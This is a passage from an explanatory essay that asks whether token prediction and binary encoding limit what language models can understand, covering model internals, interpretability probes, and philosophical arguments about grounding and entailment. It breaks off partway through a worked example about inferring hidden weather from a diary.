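# Do Token Prediction and Binary Encoding Limit What a Machine Can Understand?

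## How a language model turns text into numbers, and how researchers read them

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models. Two arguments are meant to show that no such program can understand the world. The argument from token prediction is that a model only predicts tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its input and output, so it can capture only language. The argument from binary encoding is that the zeros and ones inside the machine are abstractions that exist only for the people who interpret them.

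Both arguments start from a description of how a language model works, either "it predicts tokens" or "it is all zeros and ones." Both descriptions are true, but each leaves out steps that the dispute depends on.

### From a sentence to a probability

Before the main training begins, engineers fix a separate program called a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens from a set list of many thousands of entries. Common words usually have their own entry, so the unfinished sentence "The lake froze in" becomes four tokens: "The", "lake", "froze" and "in". The tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives the example of "photoperiodism", which may become several tokens, one of them "photo".

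The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in the list, say 17, 4205, 9318 and 52. These numbers are just labels, so tokens 4205 and 4206 may be unrelated. The numbers also don't show how a word is spelled, which can make tasks such as counting letters harder.

The model first replaces each token's ID number with a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which it looks up in a table. In large models, each vector has thousands of numbers. Unlike the IDs, the vectors are learned during training, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors.

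From there on the model keeps one running list of numbers at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds its result to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 stands for the vectors from the lookup table and the other terms for the outputs of the two kinds of component in each layer. The attention component moves information between positions. It computes a "query" at one position and compares it with a "key" at each position it can read from; the better the match, the more of that position's content it copies across. At "in", for example, attention might draw on "lake" and "froze". The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector into a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function (the original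 design sets negative entries to zero) and multiplies the result back to the old length. Because every component only adds to the stream, a researcher can take the final vector apart again and see how much each component put in.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the list. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, if the list had only three tokens, "January", "winter" and "minutes", with scores of 2.00, 1.31 and 1.31, their probabilities would be about 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A sampling procedure then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text, and the computation runs again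 for the next one.

So tokens appear only at the input and output. Between the lookup table and the final scores, the model does arithmetic on vectors, and we can't tell what those vectors represent from the input and output formats alone.

### What training rewards

In the main stage of training, the model processes existing text and an optimiser compares its probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the text goes on with "winter", to which the model gave 1/4, the loss is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. Had the text gone on with "January", at 1/2, the loss would have been 1 bit. A token with a probability of 1/1024 costs 10 bits, and one that the model held to be certain costs nothing. A bit in this sense measures surprise and is a different thing from a binary digit in the computer's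 memory. (In practice engineers mostly take natural logarithms, which multiplies every loss by the same constant.)

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). The losses on the tokens therefore add up to the loss on the whole text. For example, three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 have a joint probability of 1/16, and their losses of 1, 2 and 1 bits add up to 4 bits, which is −log₂(1/16). So a model that lowers its average loss per token gets better at assigning probabilities to whole texts, even though it produces only one token at a time.

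The optimiser computes how a small change in each of the model's weights would have changed the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. No term in the loss stands for lakes, ice or temperature. The argument from token prediction depends on whether the weights come to track these things anyway.

In Zhu's account, training now continues after next-token prediction on internet-scale text, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer, a person or a program scores it, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score depends on, for instance, whether a proof is valid or code runs, rather than on a match with an actual next token, so two answers with no wording in common can both get full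 marks.

Models can also take input other than text. In many models, an encoder turns patches of an image into vectors that enter the residual stream alongside those for words. When a model uses a tool, it writes a command, another program runs it, and the result comes back as further input. Zhu treats such an exchange as one long sequence: a task, an observation, an action, the next observation, the next action. For a model trained on complete sequences of this kind, predicting the next tokens includes both predicting the results of an action and choosing what to do after an observation. These predictions can still be inaccurate, and Zhu warns that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long stretches of interaction.

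After reinforcement learning, a language model still computes a probability for each token, one step at a time. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* reports an objection from readers that all this only adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. They are right about the output, but "it predicts tokens" describes only the form of that output and one part of the training. It doesn't explain how the network arrives at its probabilities, which nobody can infer from the training task.

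### From numbers to voltages

The argument from binary encoding concerns a lower level, at which the numbers in the residual stream become states of a chip. Suppose one entry in a vector is 0.15625. Computers store such numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. Since 0.15625 = 1/8 + 1/32, it reads 0.00101 in binary. Moving the point three places gives 1.01 × 2⁻³ with the first factor in binary, or 1.25 × 2⁻³ in decimal. The computer keeps a sign, an exponent and a fraction:

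| Format | Sign | Exponent | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0 | 01111100 (124, which is −3 + 127) | 0100000 00000000 00000000 |
| 16-bit | 0 | 01100 (12, which is −3 + 15) | 01000000 00 |

The offsets of 127 and 15 let the hardware store negative exponents as positive numbers. The 1 before the point is not stored, because every normal number in this form begins with it. The binary fraction .01 equals the remaining 0.25.

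The two formats thus store the same number as quite different strings of digits. The 32-bit format is also more precise. Around 0.15625, neighbouring values are about 0.000000015 apart in the 32-bit format and about 0.00012 apart in the 16-bit one. Both formats round numbers such as 0.1, which have no finite binary expansion.

Each binary digit corresponds to a range of voltages. In a circuit that runs between 0 and 1.2 volts, anything below 0.2 volts might count as 0 and anything above 1.0 volt as 1. Wires at 0.05 and 0.15 volts would then both register as 0 in the next circuit. Engineers leave a gap between the ranges so that a little electrical noise cannot turn one digit into the other.

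The rule that assigns voltage ranges to digits is an implementation mapping, which links physical states to abstract ones. Engineers have some freedom in choosing it. Under the active-low convention, the lower voltage counts as 1, and a single design can use both this convention and its reverse. Defenders of the argument from binary encoding take this freedom as a sign that the digits are observer-relative, meaning that the chip's voltages count as digits only because someone interprets them that way, just as paper counts as money only because people treat it as money.

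### What a probe can find, and what it can learn by itself

A model partway through the lake sentence has thousands of unlabeled numbers, called activations, at each token position. Interpretability researchers study them to find representations, which are patterns that vary with some property and that later computation can use.

The simplest instrument is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a property off the activations of a larger one. To test for the season of the year, for example, they would collect a few thousand sentences, label each with the season it describes, run them through the language model and record the activations at one layer. They would then train the probe to predict the labels from those activations. A linear probe only multiplies the activations by weights and adds up the results. Researchers score the probe on held-out sentences, which were not used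 in training, because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights could memorise the answers for the training sentences. A stricter test holds out whole groups of sentences, such as every sentence about a particular lake.

A probe can get a high held-out score even if the language model has not organised anything by season. If the activations merely preserve which word the model has just read, the probe can learn by itself that "January" goes with winter. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself in this way. They used ELMo, an older language model, and trained probes to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. English grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has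 to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The probe's selectivity is its score on the part-of-speech task minus its score on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score about the same on the real task. The large nonlinear probe does almost as well on random tags as on grammar, so its score of 97.3 is little evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the identity of the word is easier to read from the first layer.

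*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when a randomly initialised model replaces the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity cannot cleanly separate the two.

Researchers adapt the idea for quantities such as distances. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, shuffled the target values as a control, refit the probe and repeated this ten times. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error on the real targets to its error on the shuffled ones. Errors of 300 kilometres on the real targets and 1,000 on the shuffled ones would give a score of 0.7, and a probe that does no better on the real targets than on the shuffled ones scores 0.

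How much a control shows depends largely on whether it tests for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that separate successful states from failed ones, using activations from different points in a model's written-out reasoning. Such a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning a state came from and predicting the usual success rate at that point. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate intact. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat that control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, both open models. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a cleaner contrast on the task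 of tracking whether a count is odd or even. Control probes on shuffled labels scored between 0.498 and 0.502, where guessing gives 0.5, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

Besides avoiding memorisation, researchers have another reason to keep probes simple. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any causal model the researcher chooses. This concern about complex probes resembles the philosophical worry that a generous enough interpreter can find any computation in any object. But when a linear probe fails to find a property, the model may still encode it in a nonlinear form.

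### Changing the numbers

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, and later layers may never use it. To test whether they do, researchers intervene by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

One method, amnesic probing, deletes what the probe found. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property defines a direction w in the space of activations, and the researcher subtracts from the activation vector h its component along w:

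h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

With h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), the product h·w is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the researcher subtracts (2, 2), leaving (1, −1), which has no component along w. The rest of the model then runs on the altered vector. If "January" loses its lead once the season direction is gone, the deleted information probably contributed to the prediction. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". A more thorough procedure fits a new probe after each deletion and removes the direction it finds, though every removal risks damaging some neighbouring property.

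Activation patching replaces part of a model's activations instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the model on a sentence set in summer, takes the component of its activations that encodes the season, and inserts it into a run on the lake sentence. A shift in the model's prediction from "January" towards "July" would be better evidence than a drop in performance, since few kinds of damage would cause that specific error. The researcher still has to choose which layer and position to patch, and a poor choice can hide a real effect.

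Probes and the interventions built on them find only what someone thought to look for. The obvious way to search more openly is to inspect single neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder starts from the assumption that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. It learns the dictionary by minimising

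‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active and D(z) is the vector rebuilt from those entries. The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder has to make do with few entries at a time. For a vector of 4,000 numbers and a dictionary eight times as large, there would be 32,000 entries. Barez and colleagues report that one common variant allows 32 to 150 of them to be active at once. Researchers then look at the passages that activate an entry most strongly and give it a name, such as "winter" or "financial institution". An entry that corresponds to a single property in this way is a feature.

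There is reason for some caution about the names given to features. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the entries can be dead, meaning they almost never activate. Two runs on the same data with different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature has absorbed part of its direction. Barez and colleagues recommend treating the result as one workable decomposition among several. They also recommend intervening to check whether removing a feature removes the associated behaviour, whether activating it produces that behaviour, and whether other behaviours stay the same.

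### Three senses of "understand"

People who disagree about whether a model understands lakes may have different things in mind.

In one sense, a system understands a thing if it tracks the thing's structure, meaning that its internal states vary with the thing's properties and relations, and this variation guides what the system does. A model that tracks how lakes freeze would change its predictions in the right direction when the text moves the lake from Finland to Kenya, or the month from January to July, including in combinations absent from its training text. Researchers can test for this with probes and interventions.

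Referring to something is different from having accurate information about it. A traveller who has just heard the name "Ladoga" and asks where it is refers to Lake Ladoga while knowing almost nothing about it. A novelist's map of an invented lake might match a real lake in every detail and still not be a map of that lake. Reference needs grounding, which is whatever connects a symbol or representation to the thing it is about. A probe cannot supply that connection by itself. When a probe decodes "winter" from a set of activations, the researcher has chosen that label and connected it to actual winters.

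Finally, someone experiences the cold if it feels like something to them. A hydrologist who has never stood on a frozen lake can track its structure and refer to it, but none of the instruments above measures what she would gain by standing on one.

The argument from token prediction is mostly that models don't track or refer to anything beyond text. The argument from binary encoding applies first to reference, because if the digits exist only for an interpreter, what they seem to refer to would also depend on the interpreter.

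## The case that predicting text captures language and not the world

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, stated the argument from token prediction most explicitly. The two computational linguists use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth and hands. By "meaning" they mean the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which concerns something outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. Understanding an expression is getting from the form to the intent. In these terms, the argument runs:

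1. A language model's training data consist only of form.
2. Meaning relates form to communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
3. Form alone does not contain enough signal to learn that relation.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much form it gets.

Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn some meaning if its training included photos alongside the text, or pairs of sentences labeled with how they are related. Premise 1 therefore covers pretraining on plain text, but doesn't directly cover a chat assistant that has also learned from images, tool results and scored answers.

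Most of the dispute is about premise 3. People who accept it often treat four claims as one: that text doesn't connect words to things, that it lacks the world's structure, that it contains this structure only as people have already divided it up, and that it leaves much out. A person can accept one claim and reject another, and different evidence bears on each.

### Text does not connect words to things

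In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Someone who knows no Chinese would look up a word, find only other Chinese words, and look those up with the same result. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem.

Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, also describes how people get out of the circle of definitions. They ground some words directly, by trial and error with correction, until they can pick out the features that separate members of a category from everything else. A child might learn "ice" partly by slipping on it. Once she has enough such words, she can learn the rest from definitions. Harnad cites analyses of dictionaries suggesting that as few as 1,000 directly grounded words might be enough. A language model has none because it has no body to act with. He calls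 its fluency cheating because the model matches patterns across an enormous amount of text written by people whose words were grounded.

Language models compute with vectors rather than the symbols of a dictionary, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a version of Harnad's worry still applies. They ask whether any of the vectors in a model that has processed only text are about dogs, uranium or rainstorms.

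Bender and Koller illustrate the problem with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time he predicts B's replies accurately. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself. A notices nothing while she makes small talk. Then she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that, and A takes it as a meaningful reply. Later, a bear attacks A. She has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help her.

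The story's prediction about behaviour has not held up well. When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in December 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chat assistants would give A usable advice. They were trained on far more than two islanders' messages, including many accounts of bears, sticks and people defending themselves. Bender and Koller expected more text to make no difference, because people keep thinking of new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But the octopus could instead work out from the messages how ropes, levers and coconuts behave, and use that to answer questions nobody had asked before.

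None of this counts against the claim about reference. An octopus that gave perfect advice about sticks would still never have encountered one. Evidence against the claim would have to involve things as well as words, and Bender and Koller suggest such a test. A model would learn from English text and, separately, from a large collection of photos without captions. Someone would then show it a picture and ask how many of the dogs are jumping. If it could answer, that would show that text holds enough information to find the dogs. Harnad would also require that the system be able to act on the things its words refer to, while some philosophical theories of reference require less than Bender and Koller's test.

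### Text lacks the world's structure

A more sweeping claim is that text doesn't even carry information about how things in the world are related and how they change. Bender and Koller come close to this claim in a thought experiment about the programming language Java. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does when it runs, and then asking it to execute a program. They call the test ridiculous and mean it to be, because the code alone contains no information about how to execute it.

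If text lacks structure of this kind, a model that does well must be relying on shortcuts, and researchers have found models doing so. Bender and Koller cite two studies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In one, BERT did surprisingly well at choosing between arguments, but fell to chance when the researchers added examples that negated part of the originals. In the other, BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another largely by whether they shared words, and scored far below chance on pairs where that rule gives the wrong answer. More recently, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that next-token prediction mainly fits local co-occurrence statistics (which words appear near which) rather than rules that hold everywhere. During training the model always gets the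 correct preceding tokens, so it can often guess the next one from its neighbours without solving the whole problem.

Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds through brief interactions with a speaker, but not from television. This is weak evidence about machines, because the infants failed to learn even speech sounds, which are form, by passive exposure, whereas language models learn a good deal of grammar that way, as Bender and Koller themselves report.

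Of the four claims, this one is the most open to experiment, because probes and interventions can test whether a text-trained model tracks the world's structure. Its defenders would have to say in advance which results they would accept. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without example translations. They grant that high accuracy would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding, a reply someone could make to success on any task.

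Harnad can't hold this claim, because he writes that a language model can explain a new word to a person whose vocabulary is grounded, even though the model's own words are not. For that to work, the model's text must give the features that distinguish what the word names from other things. So on his account the text contains the information, but the model has no connection between that information and the things it describes.

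### Text carries the world as people have divided it up

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. In *How far can next-token prediction take us?*, the blogger Bill Benzon (2024) makes a subtler objection. He grants that text has structure but argues that Sutskever confuses the world with writers' ideas about it. Writers are aware of the world, but a model trained on text gets only their words, which come out of an interaction between the world and the writers' language and thinking. The model could therefore at best approximate the writers' concepts. Benzon also notes that writers disagree, and that nobody can reconcile the views of flat-earthers with standard astronomy.

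The distinction is fair, but a model of writers' beliefs can still capture much about the world. Writers' beliefs about lakes are mostly accurate because lakes have shaped them, so a model of those beliefs would also be a rough model of lakes. Most people likewise know about Antarctica from other people's accounts. Benzon's point matters more where people are wrong, or where they have no word for a distinction that exists in the world.

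Text can also carry regularities that none of its writers noticed. Suppose clerks in a lakeside parish recorded the date of the first ice every winter for 300 years. Each clerk saw a few dozen winters at most, so none could have known that the lake was freezing later over time. The trend would still be in the records, although in terms the clerks chose, such as "ice" and "date". Researchers could test the claim by training a model only on texts from before some discovery and checking whether it had picked up the undiscovered pattern. A model that reproduced only the errors of the period would support Benzon.

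### Text leaves much out

The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argue in *AI and the limits of language* (2022) that language itself limits what a model can learn from text. Every way of representing things, they say, compresses them and loses something. Language describes discrete objects, their properties and their relations well, but it is bad at irregular shapes, moving objects and the small adjustments that keep a surfer on a wave. Pictures and maps handle some of this better but have their own gaps, since nobody could draw "Either Picasso or Twombly". People can use terse sentences because they already share a nonlinguistic understanding of what the sentences describe. A model trained on language alone lacks that background, so they think it will never come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until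 the heat death of the universe".

Browning and LeCun grant language models more understanding than Bender and Koller do. They argue that a question usually has few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a system that regularly predicts right answers has to pick up real skills, such as explaining a joke or solving a word problem. They call this genuine but shallow understanding, and compare it to that of students who repeat their professors' jargon. Some of their examples are out of date because they reflect the limits of 2022 models rather than of language. They wrote that a model could remember only about a paragraph and could explain long division without being able to do it, but current models can work through hundreds of pages and do long division.

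Their main point is hard to deny, because a great deal has never been written down. But readers can sometimes infer what a body of text leaves unsaid. Thousands of remarks about distances and directions between places on a lake's shore might determine its outline fairly well, even if no single sentence describes it. So the claim has to be settled separately for each kind of knowledge. If a model trained only on text could predict the path of a stone sliding across rough ice as well as a model trained on video, that would count against the claim about stones on ice, but not against the claim about surfing.

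LeCun has since left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to chair a company called AMI Labs, and he has not softened his criticism. In April 2026 he told an audience that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports LeCun's view that language models are useful but won't lead to human-level intelligence, because systems trained to predict sequences of discrete tokens don't understand the world. In this form, the objection is broader than the 2022 complaint about language, because it would also apply to a model that predicted discrete codes for patches of video.

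### What assertions can and cannot reveal

Bender and Koller's Java example has a loophole. GitHub also contains tests of programs, in which a programmer asserts, for example, that x equals 3 after setting x to 3. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to be true, so the assertions provide some information about what the code does. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner could get from them.

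They gave the learner better information than any real text provides. It can ask an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. After finitely many questions, the learner has to write down a representation of each expression. The learner "emulates" the language's meaning if a second program, which cannot consult the oracle, can always tell from these representations whether two expressions have the same value in any context.

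This works if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one the oracle marks as equal to the expression. If the list begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, it stops at "4" for both "2+2" and "1+3". It represents each expression by the position of "4" in the list, and the second program only has to check whether the positions match.

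It can fail if the value of an expression depends on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages, each with a hidden number M that may be infinite. Each program contains a visible number n and checks whether n is less than M. The learner has to represent this check so that the second program can determine whether it is true for any n. If the learner queries the oracle at n = 1, 10 and 1,000, and it returns "true" each time, M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001. The check at n = 2,000 would be true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001, yet the learner has produced the same representation for both. Querying larger numbers doesn't solve this, because M could still be finite and larger than any number queried.

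The proof is sound, but its standard is severe because a single mistake at any n, however large, counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a known maximum, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. The failure also has little to do with text. A learner that could watch the programs run, but not look up M, would do no better, because each run reveals exactly what one question to the oracle does. The learner fails because it has finite evidence about infinitely many cases, and so do people who learn from the world.

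The setup also makes the value of an expression depend only on the surrounding text. In English, what "the dog" refers to depends on which dog is around. Merrill and colleagues think this dependence on the situation would, if anything, make English harder to learn, but they do not claim to have proved anything about natural languages. They also leave open what happens if the learner only has to be approximately right, which is the standard people meet.

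### Recovering entailment from probabilities

A year later, in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved a result about entailment that supports the opposite conclusion. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. "The ice is thick" entails "The lake is frozen", but not vice versa. They asked whether someone could work out which sentences entail which from the probabilities of texts alone.

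They start with a very simple kind of writer, who picks at random among the sentences he believes to be true. Suppose a lake is equally likely to have open water, thin ice or thick ice, and the writer has only the two sentences above, plus the option of stopping. With thick ice he has three choices at each step, with thin ice he has two ("The lake is frozen" or stopping), and with open water he can only stop. The probabilities that a text begins in each of these ways are:

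| Beginning of the text | Probability |
|---|---|
| The ice is thick. The lake is frozen. | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27 |
| The ice is thick. The ice is thick. | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27 |
| The lake is frozen. The ice is thick. | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27 |
| The lake is frozen. The lake is frozen. | 1/3 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 13/108 |

After "The ice is thick", the writer is as likely to write "The lake is frozen" as to repeat himself. After "The lake is frozen", he is less likely to write "The ice is thick" than to repeat himself, because the ice might be thin. Merrill and colleagues prove that, for such writers in general, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx).

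Real writers don't choose true sentences at random, so the paper moves on to what it calls Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who described the principles that people follow in conversation. A Gricean speaker tries to be informative and brief. Having said x in situation w, she says y with a probability proportional to

exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y))

where I is the information that y adds for a listener who has taken in x, c is the cost of saying y (its length, for instance), and α sets how much information counts against cost. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

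p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The right-hand side compares saying y a second time with stopping. A repeated sentence adds no information, so this ratio depends only on what y costs. If the left-hand side is the same, then y adds nothing after x either, which means that x already entailed it.

This counts against the claim that text lacks the world's structure. If a model had perfect probabilities, we could recover from it which sentences follow from which. The proof does not show that the model would know what words refer to, because someone could work through the equation without knowing what "ice" stands for. It also does not refute Benzon's claim, since the situations in the proof are the writers' beliefs. If every writer wrongly believed that frozen lakes are always safe to walk on, the equation would return that as an entailment.

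The proof assumes perfect probabilities, which nobody has. Merrill and colleagues estimate that recovering entailments between four-word sentences by counting how often texts occur would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3. For ten-word sentences it would take 10¹⁷. A language model can do better than counting because it generalises from similar sentences. In an artificial language with three situations and seven utterances, a simple model, which predicted each utterance from the previous two, distinguished entailed from non-entailed pairs better than raw counts did. Merrill and colleagues doubted that this would work for natural language, because the equation requires the probability of someone saying the same sentence twice in a row. People hardly ever do that, so training does little to make a model's estimate of it accurate.

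Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tested the equation on real models, from GPT-2 to the largest version of Meta's Llama 2. On four large collections of sentence pairs labelled by people, the models' probabilities separated entailed from non-entailed sentences well above chance, though far from perfectly. Models that predicted text better generally separated them better, and one model improved steadily during training. But the models gave entailed sentences higher probabilities than others, while the theory predicts the opposite because it assumes that speakers avoid saying what they have already implied. Only some constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or", fit the original prediction.

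The fault seems to lie in the assumption that speakers are Gricean and avoid redundancy. When the researchers searched real text for sentences already entailed by the preceding five, they found them at rates from 0.24 per cent in Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in a collection of news articles. By their rough estimate, Gricean speakers would produce such sentences at most a few times in 100,000. People restate things, draw conclusions and explain themselves, and the models had learned to predict this. So next-token training does pick up something connected with entailment, but not through the equation in the proof. The test also uses only a model's output probabilities, so it can't show whether the model works out what follows from what or relies on something that tends to accompany entailment, such as a close match in topic between two sentences.

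## The case that predicting text well requires modelling what it describes

Sutskever, whose view Benzon disputes, starts from the same training task as the critics but reaches the opposite conclusion. He said on a podcast in 2023 that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to ...". Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote this remark in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call the intuition natural but not formal, and try to make it precise.

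Suppose a shop receipt lists items at 2.40, 3.15 and 1.99, and the total comes next. A model can learn from word frequencies that a total has two decimals and exceeds the price of any single item, but that leaves hundreds of candidates. To give 7.54 a high probability, the model has to add the prices or do something equivalent, because there are too many possible receipts to memorise the sums.

The general argument is that text has regularities because some process produced it. If the earlier text carries information about the state of that process, and the state affects what comes next, a model that ignores the information has a higher loss than one that uses it. Training lowers the loss, so it favours models that track the process. For most text, the process includes the writer as well as her subject. A model would best predict a letter about a frozen lake by tracking both the ice and what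 the writer knows about it. Predicting text can be harder than writing it, because a novelist can give a character any name she likes, while a model has to work out from the preceding pages which name she would choose.

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, add that people have spent centuries writing down the results of observation and experiment, so texts are "tightly tethered to the world". They regard next-token prediction as a way of acquiring a language, and think that acquiring it this way implies nothing about what a model can then do with it. They also say that these points prove nothing positive about current models.

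### The training task and the mechanism it produces

In the Astral Codex Ten essay on next-token prediction, Scott Alexander argues that saying a language model "only predicts tokens" confuses levels of description. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction, but a person working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain also learns by constantly predicting what the senses will deliver next and correcting itself when it is wrong. A child might learn addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child has still learned addition. Likewise, Alexander says, next-token prediction shapes a network but doesn't describe the steps the network goes through.

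His example is a study by Anthropic researchers of how the company's model, Claude, predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters already in the line as positions on winding curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares these quantities by rotating the curves.

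The argument shows that a model trained to predict tokens need not contain only word statistics. It doesn't show that the model must contain more, because the training task doesn't determine the mechanism, which could still be a collection of shortcuts. Alexander writes only that the inside of a model "probably" looks like a world model. His comparison with the brain is also loose, since the brain predicts sense data that come from things, while a language model predicts what people write about things. But the distinction between the training task and the mechanism it produces holds even if predictive coding is wrong about brains.

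### A diary of hidden weather

A small example shows why a predictor might need to track something that is not in its input. The weather in some town is either sunny or rainy, and each day it has a 0.9 probability of staying the same as the day before. A diarist writes one word a day, "dry" or "wet", and the word matches the weather with probability 0.9. The predictor is given these probabilities and the diarist's words, but not the weather.

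If the predictor ignores the earlier words, "dry" and "wet" are equally likely, and the loss is 1 bit per word. Suppose instead that it uses yesterday's word, which was "dry". Then yesterday was sunny with probability 0.9, so today is sunny with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The chance of another "dry" is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. By symmetry, the chance of "wet" following "wet" is the same, so the average loss falls to about 0.80 bits.

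To use more of the diary, the predictor can keep a running estimate of the weather and correct it after each word. Shai and colleagues write the rule as

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

η lists the current probabilities of sun and rain. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that the weather goes from one state to another and the diarist then writes x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. For "dry", the table contains 0.81 for sun followed by sun, 0.01 for sun followed by rain, and 0.09 for rain followed by either state.

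After one "dry", η is (0.9, 0.1). If the next word is "dry" too, the numerator is

(0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.09, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09) = (0.738, 0.018)

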